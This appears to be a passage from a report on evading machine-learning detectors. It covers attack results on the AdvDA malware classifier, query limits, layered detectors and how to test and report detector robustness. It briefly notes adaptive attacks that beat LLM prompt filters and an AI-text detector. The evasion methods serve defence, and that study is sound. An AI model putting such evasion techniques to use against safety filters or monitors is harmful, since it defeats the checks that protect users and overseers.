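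Li and colleagues used two attacks on AdvDA, which reads a program as an image. The white-box attack used gradients to change every pixel slightly, but it didn't produce a working program. The black-box attack, MalGuise, rearranged parts of the actual program while preserving what it did. It used the detector's score, had up to 240 search steps per program, and could make the file at most 5% larger. Li and colleagues then trained versions of AdvDA on one attack or the other. The table gives averages over five months and three false positive rates.

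| Attacks used in training | Success of strong pixel attack | Success of MalGuise | Malware caught without an attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Weak pixel changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Strong pixel changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| MalGuise on new files | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| MalGuise on old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

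Training on weak pixel changes reduced the success rate of equally weak attacks to 3.2%, but changes four times as large still succeeded 75.9% of the time. Training on pixel changes gave little protection against MalGuise, and training on MalGuise gave none against pixel changes. The quickest useful defence was to train on the newest files after MalGuise had modified them, which more than halved that attack's success rate and barely affected ordinary detection. Using MalGuise to modify the older files as well took most of a day, and training on them ruined the detector.

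The 12.9% success rate against the undefended version is less reassuring than it looks. Li and colleagues attacked only files that all nine of their detectors had caught, which are presumably the easiest to recognise. AdvDA also missed about 30% of malware before any attack. MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, the detector that reads raw bytes, so the low rate probably depends on how AdvDA processes files.

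### Limiting what attackers can learn

Hiding a detector's scores makes its weaknesses harder to find but doesn't fix them. Against the linear spam filters, attackers who saw only verdicts needed roughly three times as many queries as an attacker who saw scores. If the same ratio held for the attack on Pangram, it would take only about 450 queries instead of 150.

A cap on queries has the same limitation. If each account can check ten texts a day, an attacker who needs 150 queries can make them in 15 days with one account, or in one day with 15 accounts. The cap would also force a teacher with 30 essays to spread the checks over three days. It is more useful when an attack needs many queries for each file, as MalGuise does, or when new accounts are expensive.

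Neither measure affects an attacker who doesn't query the detector. Yang and colleagues' attacker sent no queries and computed one set of changes to apply to all malware. When the attacker computed the changes using a substitute similar to the Windows classifier, they evaded that classifier alone in 77.7–100% of cases, depending on the size of the changes. The attacker knew which features the classifier used. Keeping those features secret, or scrambling the input with a secret key as Gmail did for its file-type model, makes a substitute harder to build, but only until attackers learn the secret.

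### Combining detectors

Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, running one detector trained on pixel attacks alongside another trained on MalGuise, and flagging a file if either detects it. An attacker would then have to evade both detectors with the same file.

The benefit of adding a second detector depends on how often both detectors miss the same files. If an attack evades one detector 10% of the time and the other 5% of the time, it evades both 0.5% of the time if the failures are independent, but 5% of the time if every file that evades the second also evades the first. A second detector can also add false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless files can together flag up to 2%, and keeping the total at 1% would then require stricter thresholds, which would make the detectors miss more malware.

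Detectors that examine different evidence are less likely to share failures. For example, an attacker can change a malicious program's bytes, but the program may still behave suspiciously when it runs. In the simulated company network, stricter limits on when a language model could close an alert nearly halved the attacker's success against the cheaper model. Those limits depended partly on other software's risk rating. Combining prompt filters that all read the same text didn't stop the adaptive attacks on them. Layers usually make attacks take more effort, especially when a change that helps against one layer doesn't help against the next.

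### Using features that are hard to change

Developers can remove a weakness if the attacker can't change the feature behind it without defeating the attack, but making most features hard to change isn't enough. In Yang and colleagues' Windows data, the attacker could alter only 17 of 2,381 features, and could only increase them. Changes of up to a quarter of each feature's range still evaded the classifier 77.7% of the time. The evasion rate rose to 97.6% at half the range and 100% at three quarters.

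A linear detector shows why changing so few features can be enough to evade detection. Suppose a malicious file scores 3 points above the threshold, and each of the 17 features can subtract up to 0.25. Together they can subtract 4.25, so an attacker can get the file through without changing the other 2,364 features. If developers limit each of the 17 to 0.1, the most they can subtract is 1.7, and the file stays above the threshold. Defenders therefore need to limit the total an attacker can subtract from the score, rather than the number of features the attacker can change.

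Defenders can control evasion most simply by discarding the features that attackers can change. A random forest trained without those features resisted every attack in its test and lost little accuracy on ordinary files, but an unknown attack might still lower the value of one of the remaining features.

The most dependable features come from something the adversary needs, such as the computation in a hidden training run or the number of people a phisher writes to. The adversary can cut back on either, but the attack then achieves less or requires more resources.

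### How to test and report a deployed detector

A useful report includes the detector's version and the test date, since Pangram's results on GPT-5.4 changed within two months. Miyachi and Uys tested the version that BitMind's customers were using at publication and released their test software so others can check the results. They also reported the share of fakes the detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%. On the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, that share was only 24%, although the detector's AUC of 0.822 was slightly higher than the best commercial competitor's.

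Defenders should set the threshold using data available before the test period, and report the false positive rate it actually produced. Li and colleagues set their thresholds on harmless files from the older collection. But their harmless files had no dates, so they had to assume that ordinary software didn't change, and their experiment can't show whether false alarms would increase over time.

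Attack success rates need a clear denominator. Suppose researchers attack two detectors with the same 100 malicious files:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Files caught before the attack | 90 | 50 |
| Caught files that then evaded it | 18 | 5 |
| Attack success rate | 20% | 10% |
| Files still caught after the attack | 72 | 45 |

Detector B has the lower attack success rate but protects its users much less. Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem by attacking only the files that every detector had caught. This made the rates comparable, but it excluded every file the weakest detector had missed, and one monthly comparison had only 54 files. Reporting the share of all malicious files still caught after the attack, next to the success rate, would avoid the problem without discarding files.

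Readers also need to know what the attacker could see, how many queries and attempts each target allowed, and whether the attacker had adapted to the whole system. The last point matters because Yang and colleagues found that a change that nearly always fools a classifier can still trigger a drift detector. Separate results for new periods, sources and attack families would show where the system is weakest.

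Testing has to continue after release, but checking random inputs that the detector passed reveals little about rare threats. The malware detector that catches 950 of the 1,000 malicious files in a million passes about 989,000 files, 50 of them malicious. A random sample of 10,000 passed files would contain about 0.5 malicious files on average. An organisation can learn more by regularly having people write new attacks against the live system in a controlled test and counting how many get through.
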